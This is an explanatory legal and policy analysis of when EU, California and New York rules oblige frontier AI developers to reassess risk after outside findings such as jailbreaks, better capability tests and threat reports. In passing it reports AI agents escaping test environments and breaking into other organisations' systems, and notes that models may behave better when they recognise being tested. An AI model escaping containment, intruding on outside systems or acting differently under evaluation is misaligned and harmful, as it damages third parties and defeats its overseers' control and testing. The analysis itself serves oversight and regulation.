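# When new outside research obliges frontier AI developers to reassess risk

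## What a risk conclusion rests on, and how outside findings can undermine it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for their potential to contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Before release, the company has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable and record that judgement, with its reasons, as a risk conclusion.

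The model may then stay on the market for many months while outsiders continue to study it. Researchers publish jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Independent testers sometimes get the model to do more than its developer did. Security companies and government agencies publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe how real attackers operate. Any of these can cast doubt on an old risk conclusion, and the legal question is when the developer must review it. Such a review is called a reassessment, whether or not the conclusion changes. A trigger is an event or finding that makes a reassessment due before any scheduled date.

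Three laws are relevant. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", currently those whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code and that Meta would not sign. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027,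 as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Both state laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Four supports

A risk conclusion rests on what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, who is likely to attack and with what means, and the limit the developer compares the result against.

Capability comes first because a model that can't help with a weapon needs no filter against weapon questions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, each covered model goes through a set of tests before release. The scores are proxies, since testers can't have a model carry out a real attack. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove the model has it, so OpenAI also weighs other evidence, such as probing by human experts and tests by outside parties. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers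 make to bring out everything a model can do. Better prompts or tools may get more from the same model, so OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. Developers attack their own safeguards before release and often pay outsiders to do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, addresses models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably defeat their protections. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but won't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

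How strong a filter has to be depends on which attackers the developer expects. Anthropic distinguishes an individual with, say, an undergraduate science degree from a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A filter that stops the individual may not stop the team. Some of the evidence about likely attackers comes from outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

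A risk conclusion also rests on a limit, which developers set themselves. OpenAI, for example, sorts capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The EU Code requires developers to define their criteria in advance, which CSET considers an important restraint because it prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

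Developers can, however, change the limits they set. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. News about a competitor can also lead to changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause from an OpenAI framework that lets the company, under certain conditions, adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. An outside finding can therefore lead a developer to relax the standard behind a risk conclusion, as well as cast doubt on the conclusion itself.

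The developer documents all of this. OpenAI records its justification for accepting the risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. Listing these conditions is useful because it identifies what should trigger a reassessment. For example, if a developer writes "we assume nobody has a universal jailbreak", meaning one that works across many kinds of request, it should reassess the risk when someone finds one.

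### The same model, a different answer

Suppose a developer worries that its model will help unskilled criminals break into hospital networks. It assumes that 200 people a year will try. Its tests suggest that the safeguards stop 99 percent of them, which leaves two. In its capability tests, unskilled users with the model's help break in successfully one time in twenty. The developer therefore expects 0.1 successful attacks a year (2 × 1/20), or one every ten years. This is half its limit of 0.2 a year, so it concludes that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

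Now three things happen, first one at a time and then all together.

| Finding | Attempts a year | Get past the safeguards | Then succeed | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (at release) | 200 | 1% | 5% | 0.1 |
| A new jailbreak | 200 | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| A better capability test | 200 | 1% | 25% | 0.5 |
| A report of automated attacks | 2,000 | 1% | 5% | 1 |
| All three | 2,000 | 10% | 25% | 50 |

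The model has not changed. Each finding alone pushes the estimate over the limit, and because the factors multiply, the three together push it to 250 times the limit. The safety margin of two looked prudent on release day but gave little protection against any of the findings.

The findings differ in what they imply about the past. If the better test is right, the true figure was 0.5 from the start and the developer was wrong on release day. A jailbreak is less clear, because the vulnerability was probably there all along but became dangerous when people learned of it, which can happen through publication. The attack report might describe criminals who were always there or a gang that started last month. So a reassessment can lead the developer to correct the old record, make a new estimate for the future, or both.

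Real risk conclusions seldom come with numbers this precise. OpenAI calls its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold a "holistic judgment", and Anthropic publishes ratings such as "low" and "very low". When the limit is a phrase rather than a number, someone has to judge whether a new finding means the phrase no longer fits.

Anthropic faced this decision in August 2026. As The Next Web reported, the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and converse with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic then had one of its models search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or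 deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic later changed its published risk assessment for February 2026 from "very low" to "low", although the models it covered were the same. The original assessment had omitted the feedback platforms, and the company reasoned that one such gap made other unknown gaps more likely.

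In the same month, and on weaker evidence, Anthropic raised a separate rating, for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers did not intend), from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its original arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff disagreed about the rating. A company with the same facts and slightly more confidence could have left the rating unchanged.

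### Four duties

"Reassess the risk" sounds like one obligation. In practice it covers four, and a law can impose some of them without the rest.

The duty to look means searching for new findings, and the duty to review means reconsidering the risk conclusion in light of them. The duty to revise means changing the record, and the duty to act means changing the product or its safeguards. Anthropic did all four for its feedback platforms. It found the gap, reviewed the transcripts, changed the February rating, and began running the filters on that traffic in April. This does not establish whether any law would have required each step.

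A developer can easily meet one of these duties without meeting the others. It can patch a jailbreak overnight without updating the file, so that a regulator who reads the file a month later sees a conclusion that rests on safeguards the company has since replaced. Another developer might rewrite its report candidly but leave the model on sale unchanged. A third might review a finding carefully, conclude that the old judgement stands, and have nothing to revise. That outcome is legitimate, but outsiders can't tell it from a failure to review unless the developer keeps a record of the review.

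The duty to look for outside research is the easiest to overlook and probably the most important, because a developer that has to review only what it already knows about can avoid reviews by not reading the research. OpenAI lists external research and monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments. Its commitment to review is less firm, since it says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Its commitment to revise is firmer, at least for models under the EU Act, where it undertakes to update the model's report as appropriate if the basis for accepting the risks has materially weakened.

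For each law and case that follows, inside AI and outside it, we ask whether the company had to look, review, revise, or act.

### Dates, events and open standards

Legislators can word such a duty in three main ways. They can set a fixed date, name an event, or use an open standard, which is a general phrase that someone interprets case by case.

Companies write their own policies in the same three ways. One is to set a fixed date, as Anthropic does by promising to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. This makes it clear when a report is due, but if a jailbreak appears a week after one report, the next report to cover it may be nearly six months away.

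Naming events that trigger a reassessment closes that gap only for the events the drafter anticipated. Anthropic also promises an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both commitments concern a new Anthropic model, so neither covers an outsider's discovery about an existing one.

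An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer to covering outside findings. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks, reports that Anthropic used to have to do a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, or after six months' worth of improvements in elicitation methods. Outside research could have met the second condition as worded, but Anthropic measured it in calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvement itself. The study also found that Anthropic announced its new reporting schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the compute trigger.

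Open-ended standards can cover findings that nobody foresaw. The EU Code relies heavily on two such standards, "state of the art" and "reasonable grounds", while the two American state laws rely more on yearly review and on developers' own promises.

The usual argument for open standards is that they keep pace with the technology. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules for frontier AI can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A 2024 rule naming particular jailbreak tests would be of little use today, whereas a duty to use the best available tests covers new ones as they appear. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

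They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and they attach demanding conditions to this advice. Regulators and third parties have to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments have to build up expertise urgently. The main weakness of an open standard is that the developer interprets it first and has reasons to avoid a review, which may cost money, delay a product or produce an awkward document. If no regulator is able to challenge the developer's interpretation, it in effect becomes the law.

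The other objection is that nobody knows in advance what an open standard requires. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines a neighbouring phrase in the AI Act, an "appropriate level of accuracy" for certain AI systems, and finds no explanation in the Act of what level is appropriate or how anyone should determine it. European lawmakers normally leave such gaps to technical standards bodies, whose adopted standards give companies a legal presumption that they comply. For frontier models that route is shut for now. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on safety tests for AI agents, notes that nobody has even requested the relevant standards, and that following the Code helps to demonstrate compliance without creating the presumption. (CSET had written in 2025 that it would.)

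Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that detailed rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are better when the same question comes up often. For frontier AI, his reasoning supports both. There are few companies to regulate, which favours a standard. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But each company has to decide whether it must reassess risk every time somebody publishes a new jailbreak or a higher test score, which favours a rule.

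## The EU Code of Practice: reasonable grounds and the state of the art

Of the three laws, the EU's comes closest to an explicit duty to reassess a model because of what outsiders have found. The details are in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), sets out ten commitments divided into numbered measures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

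Signatories write two kinds of document. The Framework describes how the company assesses and manages severe risks across all its models. A Model Report covers the risks and safeguards of one model. The company sends it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI, by the time the model reaches the market. Measure 7.2 requires each Model Report to contain a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, which is the EU version of the risk conclusion.

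### Where a developer has to look

Signatories have a broad duty to look for information during a full risk assessment. Measure 3.1 requires them to search for information that could bear on any model, and suggests literature reviews, web searches, incident databases, expert interviews and studies of what competing models can do. Measure 2.1 also requires them to consider relevant information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other bodies the AI Office endorses for this purpose. This information counts if it has been released publicly. For example, if the AI Office published a warning about a new jailbreak, every signatory would have to consider it in its next full assessment.

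Signatories have to do a full assessment only before release and when certain triggers occur later. This makes the duty to read the literature somewhat circular, because a developer must read it when reassessing a model but may need to read it to learn that a reassessment is due.

Measure 3.5 partly solves this by requiring "post-market monitoring" from a model's release until its retirement. One stated purpose is to find out whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), its affordances (such as the tools and computing power it can use) and its effects. They must also "take into account" eleven example methods, including bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, support for independent research, and monitoring of public forums, social media and software repositories. Because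 signatories only have to take these methods into account, a developer could decide against forum monitoring for good reasons and still comply.

On paper, the rules on outside evaluators are firmer. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not hold back publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. A developer that receives a finding this way can hardly claim later that it didn't know about it.

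Measure 9.1 requires signatories to keep track of serious incidents, such as deaths and major cyberattacks, by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. Signatories therefore need people who read research, but those people are looking for harm that has already happened, which a paper demonstrating a jailbreak in a laboratory may not report.

The Code is weakest on research into other developers' models. If a university team publishes an attack tested only on a competitor's system, Measure 3.1 covers that paper during a full assessment, but the continuous monitoring under Measure 3.5 concerns the developer's own model. A regulator could still argue that a developer can't monitor its model properly while ignoring attacks that would probably work on it. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which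 supports that argument, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

### What counts as reasonable grounds

The main trigger for reassessment is in Measure 7.6, which requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The signatory must base the update on a new full assessment.

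The Code's glossary does not define "reasonable grounds". In ordinary legal usage the phrase means evidence that would persuade a sensible person in the same position, which is less than proof. A developer therefore can't wait for a journal to accept a paper that is already credible. It also can't rely on disbelief that is sincere but unreasonable.

Measure 7.6 counts the time for an update from when the signatory "becomes aware" of the grounds, which seems to reward a developer for not reading the relevant research. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how lawyers might deal with this, although it interprets a different part of the Code, on who inside a company answers for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions, the purpose, and two principles of EU law: proportionality, and *effet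 utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect. For Measure 7.6, the ordinary meaning favours the developer that didn't know, but the surrounding provisions and the purpose support the opposite reading, because signatories monitor their models partly to discover such grounds. The AI Office might not need to resolve this, since it could treat the failure to monitor as a departure from Measure 3.5.

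The grounds must concern the justification, not the risk itself. Suppose a developer argues in its Model Report that a model is safe because it can't design a certain toxin, and an outside test shows that it can. The risk may still be acceptable, because the developer's filters might block such requests. But the reason in the report is wrong, and the developer has to write down a better one. Focusing on the justification also gives developers an incentive to be vague, because a vague justification is harder to undermine. The AI Office can object to vagueness, since Measure 7.2 requires detail and the Office receives the report without redactions, except any required by national security law.

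The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially undermined." An argument can be undermined without being refuted, and whether the weakening is material presumably depends on how much the argument relied on the weakened part. Similarly, the Code requires developers to test safeguards more thoroughly the more a risk conclusion depends on them. A drop of five percentage points in the success rate of a model's filters may be material if they are the only thing keeping the public from a dangerous capability, but it hardly matters if the model lacks that capability.

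Measure 7.6 then gives examples of grounds, including changes to the model, changes in how people use it, and serious incidents or near misses involving it or a similar model. The example that best fits outside research concerns "developments" and covers three situations.

One is a development that undermines the "external validity" of past tests, meaning how well their results predict the model's behaviour outside the test. For instance, researchers might show that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Past results would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

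Another is a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods". This can apply even if nobody has found a problem with the model in question. If an outside group publishes a technique that elicits much more capability from other models, the developer may have grounds to reassess before anyone knows what the technique would reveal about its own model. That is demanding but sensible, because a developer whose test missed a capability can't discover the mistake by looking at the same test again.

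The last is a catch-all for developments that "for other reasons suggest" that the assessment is materially inaccurate, and "suggest" sets a low threshold. Jailbreaks fit here, and so do threat-intelligence reports, because the Code treats the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors as a possible source of risk.

The Code's examples are probably best read as counting only when they bear on the developer's particular justification. Otherwise the phrase "materially undermined" would add nothing, and a developer could be reassessing all year, because test methods improve constantly and there will always be a similar model that has had a near miss. A strict regulator could reply that the Code calls these events examples of grounds and attaches no further condition.

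Developers can reduce this uncertainty by defining some of the triggers for reassessment themselves. Measure 7.2 requires them to give both the justification and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Measure 7.6's first example of reasonable grounds is that one of these conditions has come true.

However, a developer has reason to write few such conditions, or to write ones that are unlikely to be met. Outsiders will have trouble noticing, because Measure 10.2 only requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce risk. It does not expressly require the summaries to include the conditions, so a researcher's findings could meet one without the researcher knowing it existed.

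### Best practice and the state of the art

The Code makes an unusual distinction by placing the state of the art ahead of best practice. Best practice is what developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time, while the state of the art is at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Data protection law also uses the term "state of the art", but without this ranking.

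The difference matters for outside research because a handful of companies determine best practice, and a new test that none of them accepts doesn't change it. A university laboratory or a small testing company can advance the state of the art without their acceptance. The drafters did not explain when a new method becomes part of the state of the art. A single unreviewed paper might be enough, or other groups might first have to repeat the result.

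The Code requires signatories to use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" for testing models, eliciting their capabilities, modelling and estimating risk, and checking whether safeguards work. The safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough under attack. So if somebody publishes a better way to attack filters, the developer's next full assessment has to test its filters at least that well, but the developer doesn't have to adopt a better filter that somebody publishes if its old one is still good enough.

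Under recital (a), one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. For example, a small model that fails basic chemistry questions even with expert help doesn't need a months-long study of whether it could help make nerve gas. The exception will seldom apply to the worst risks from the strongest models, because a round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

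Recital (c), on proportionality, is more useful to developers because it spares them from repeating assessments that are "still appropriate" to the model's risks. If a new jailbreak appears, for example, a developer can keep its old results on the model's knowledge of chemistry and redo its assessment of the safeguards. Measure 7.6 names better test methods as possible grounds for an update, so an assessment can become inadequate even if nobody has shown that its result was wrong. A developer would therefore be stretching the recital if it insisted that every old assessment remains appropriate until someone proves otherwise.

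Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for relying on best practice or the state of the art, and to show both to the AI Office on request. A developer that reads a paper and decides that its own risk conclusion still stands should therefore be able to show the AI Office when and why it decided this, though the public won't see the record.

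### Dates, exemptions and deadlines

The Code also requires a signatory to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A signatory is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.

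This last exemption removes the regular check when outside research advances but the model stays the same. Suppose a developer leaves a model unchanged for a year while outsiders find three jailbreaks and a better test. The test may show that the model could always do more than the developer thought, but the model's capabilities haven't changed. One could argue that a new jailbreak changes the model's affordances. The Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", but doesn't make clear which of the two it is. On the more natural reading, the six-month deadline never applies to an unchanged model, so a purely external development matters for the Model Report only if it gives the developer reasonable grounds.

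The exemption is defensible because, if nothing has changed, a new report would only repeat the old one, and the staff who write it could be testing models instead. But the developer decides whether anything has changed, and a fixed reporting date would at least force it to consider the question.

The Code says updates "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of the grounds for them, without saying how long that is. "Should" is also weaker than "will", the word the drafters generally used for what signatories must do. The Code is stricter about deliberate changes to a model, which a developer cannot release until it has finished the update, and about serious incidents, for which first reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. An updated Model Report must reach the AI Office within five business days of being "confirmed",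 but confirmation means approval under the developer's own procedures.

Two other passages suggest a range for how long an update can reasonably take. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, so a proper retest may well take a month. The Code also allows six months for a related but less direct problem, discussed below. A developer that took more than six months to update a report it knew to be wrong would have trouble calling the delay reasonable.

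### The Framework and models that borrow their safety case

Measure 1.3 sets a separate trigger for Frameworks. A signatory must assess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The Measure has no exemption for companies whose models haven't changed. One of its examples is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". This describes a jailbreak more directly than anything in Measure 7.6, where safeguards fall under the catch-all.

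A Framework assessment covers whether the company's processes suit the risks of its models and whether the company has followed them. It does not reassess a particular model. An honest assessment would often require the company to revisit a specific risk conclusion, though, because a company that finds its method for testing filters outdated can hardly leave every result of that method in place. The Code does not state this step explicitly. It requires the company to update the Framework without undue delay after the assessment and to keep it at least state of the art.

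An outside finding about one model can also affect others. Under Appendix 2, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant light tests, and the developer knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer is then exempt from several requirements for the new model, including independent outside evaluation and six-monthly updates.

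A reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know it well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. If an outside finding provides such grounds, the model loses its reference status and other models can no longer rely on it. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Outside findings rarely trigger a fixed deadline like this. But six months is a long time for a model to stay on the market after the argument for its safety has failed, and Appendix 2 doesn't say who decides that a reference model has lost its status.

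### One jailbreak, clause by clause

In a hypothetical case, a developer's Model Report records that its filters stop 99 percent of dangerous biology requests. The report includes a safety margin, as Measure 4.1 requires, and states that the risk remains acceptable as long as the filters stop at least 95 percent. It lists a fall below that level as a condition under which its justification would no longer hold. A university team then publishes a way of rewording requests that reduces the filters' success rate to 80 percent.

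Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, the developer expected 100 to get through and was prepared to accept 500. With the new method, 2,000 get through.

| Provision | Effect in this case | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, monitoring | The developer should find the paper, which concerns its own model | Continuous |
| Measure 1.2, continuous assessment | It tests more widely or starts a full assessment | None stated |
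| Measure 7.6, Model Report | Its own condition has come true, so it reassesses the model and updates the report | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| Measure 4.2, decision to proceed | 80 is below 95, so it improves the filters, restricts access or withdraws the model | None stated for a model already on sale |
| Measure 7.7, notification | It gives the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after the company approves it |
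| Measure 1.3, Framework | It assesses the Framework too, if the failure casts doubt on its methods | None stated for the assessment |
| Appendix 2, reference models | If the model's risks now look unacceptable, a smaller model that relied on it loses its exemptions | Six months |

Measure 4.2 requires developers to act, which can extend to recalling a model. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak shows that a frontier model can in practice be removed from the market.

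Even a small study can provide reasonable grounds when the gap between the expected and observed results is wide enough. The developer might first object to the study's size, but suppose the researchers tried 50 requests and ten got through. If the filters stopped 95 percent of such requests, a result at least that bad would occur by chance about once in 6,000 studies. The developer could also run its own check within days, and would struggle to explain why it hadn't.

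A better objection is that the percentage covers all dangerous requests, not just those that use the new method. If only one dangerous request in ten uses it, the filters stop 80 percent of those and 99 percent of the rest, or 97.1 percent overall, which is still within the margin. Whether this objection works depends on how the developer worded its report, but a regulator should give it little weight in any case, because the people most likely to build a weapon are also the most likely to look up the best jailbreak. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust "under adversarial pressure", which an average over mostly unskilled attempts doesn't measure.

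If the developer fixes the filters overnight and gets back to 98 percent, an update to the report still seems due. The developer could argue that the justification holds again, since 98 is above 95, but Measure 7.6 applies where the justification "has been" undermined or a listed condition "has materialised", and both things happened, if only for a day. The report also describes safeguards that the developer has since replaced. The reassessment behind the update could be short, because the developer can reuse whatever the jailbreak didn't affect.

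The result is different if the method lowers the figure to 96 percent. Four times as many requests get through as the developer had recorded, but the margin is still sufficient and none of the listed conditions has been met. The AI Office could still argue that an assessment wrong by a factor of four is "materially inaccurate". The developer would answer that the margin exists to absorb such errors. That would be a reasonable answer, because Measure 4.1 tells developers to allow for attackers who get around safeguards.

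The width of the margin therefore matters a great deal. If the developer had written 75 percent in its report instead of 95, the university's finding would have fallen within the margin, and the developer could have argued that it didn't have to do anything. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so someone at the AI Office would have to read the original report closely and object to the 75 percent figure, ideally before anyone publishes a jailbreak.

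### Enforcement by the AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties are binding, but nobody can fine a company merely for departing from the Code. Article 55 doesn't mention new outside research. However, the Act's recitals call for continuous assessment throughout a model's life, and the Code sets specific triggers for it.

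A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. Meta, for example, could design different triggers for reassessment, but it couldn't plausibly claim to assess risk continuously if it never reassessed it.

The Act gives the Commission, acting mostly through the AI Office, a series of powers:

- Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
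- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, for instance if the answers are insufficient or after an alert.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

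The alert may be the most promising of these for an outside researcher. A developer can ignore an email from a university team, but if the team convinces the panel, the AI Office may question the developer and test the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for negligent as well as intentional breaches. Negligence matters here because a developer that misses an important paper will usually have done so through carelessness.

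The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

The Commission asked developers, among other things, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further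 request and then fine it for failing to reply.

Later requests concerned incidents over the summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

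In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarising reporting by Rapporteur). The question about risk assessment is the closest the Commission has publicly come to asking whether a developer reassessed risk when it should have.

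No enforcement action has yet been based on a missed reassessment. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

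Such a case might fail because the AI Act exempts research activities, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act extends that far. The same question applies to Google. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

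The AI Office would also struggle to spot a missed reassessment, because a developer that sees no reasonable grounds for one sends nothing. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, The Future Society and other organisations complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on test results. For Measure 7.6, the AI Office would need to follow the jailbreak literature itself, try new methods on models already on sale, and ask developers whose reports have not changed to explain why.

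## New York and California: annual review and the developer's own promises

Neither New York's nor California's law contains anything like Measure 7.6. Both require a large developer to publish a Framework, follow it and review it once a year, and both let the developer decide what, if anything, triggers an earlier review. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, contained several duties that an outside finding could have triggered. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment, S8828, that removed most of them.

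### The two versions of the RAISE Act

The December version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol" and review it every year in light of changes in its models' capabilities and in "industry best practices". A new jailbreak doesn't change a model's capabilities or, by itself, industry practice, so a developer could have finished its yearly review without considering one.

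Two other duties went further. One barred a developer from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or an AI acting on its own. The Act defined deploying to include making a model available to others. New York's attorney general could therefore have argued that a developer broke the rule every day it kept selling a model whose filters no longer worked. The developer would have replied that it deployed the model once, on release day, when the risk looked reasonable.

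A developer also had 72 hours to report any "safety incident". These included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A published universal jailbreak could well have qualified, even if nobody had used it to hurt anyone. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, which would have helped a regulator compare an outside result with the original.

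Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her objection was fair, because nobody could have told a developer in advance which risks were unreasonable. The amendment solved this by borrowing from California. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it replaced the protocol with a "frontier AI framework", the term in SB 53. The amended Act specifies which subjects a developer must write about, but mostly lets the developer choose what to promise.

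The final wording published by the New York State Senate follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) almost clause for clause.

| | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | For "any changes to the capabilities of their frontier models and industry best practices" | "Review and, as appropriate, update" the Framework | Same words as the amended RAISE Act |
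| Standards and best practice | Best practices count in the yearly review | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" incorporating standards and "industry consensus best practices" | Describe how the developer "approaches" this |
| Earlier updates | No provision | Describe "any criteria that trigger updates" | Same words |
| After a material change | Publish the new version | Publish the new version and "a justification" within 30 days | Same duty |
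| Excessive risk | No deployment | No such ban | No such ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; failed controls can count | 72 hours; most kinds require actual harm | 15 days; same kinds |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

### A jailbreak under the final text

The university team described earlier found a method that lowered the effectiveness of a model's filters from 99 to 80 percent. The EU Code would have required the developer to reassess the model after this finding. It is hard to find a clause in New York or California law that would require the developer to do anything in response.

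The annual review could be almost a year away. It covers the Framework rather than any particular model, and the amended RAISE Act no longer lists what the developer should consider. The best-practices clause doesn't help much either, because a jailbreak isn't a practice. A new way of testing filters could become a best practice, but only after the industry has adopted it.

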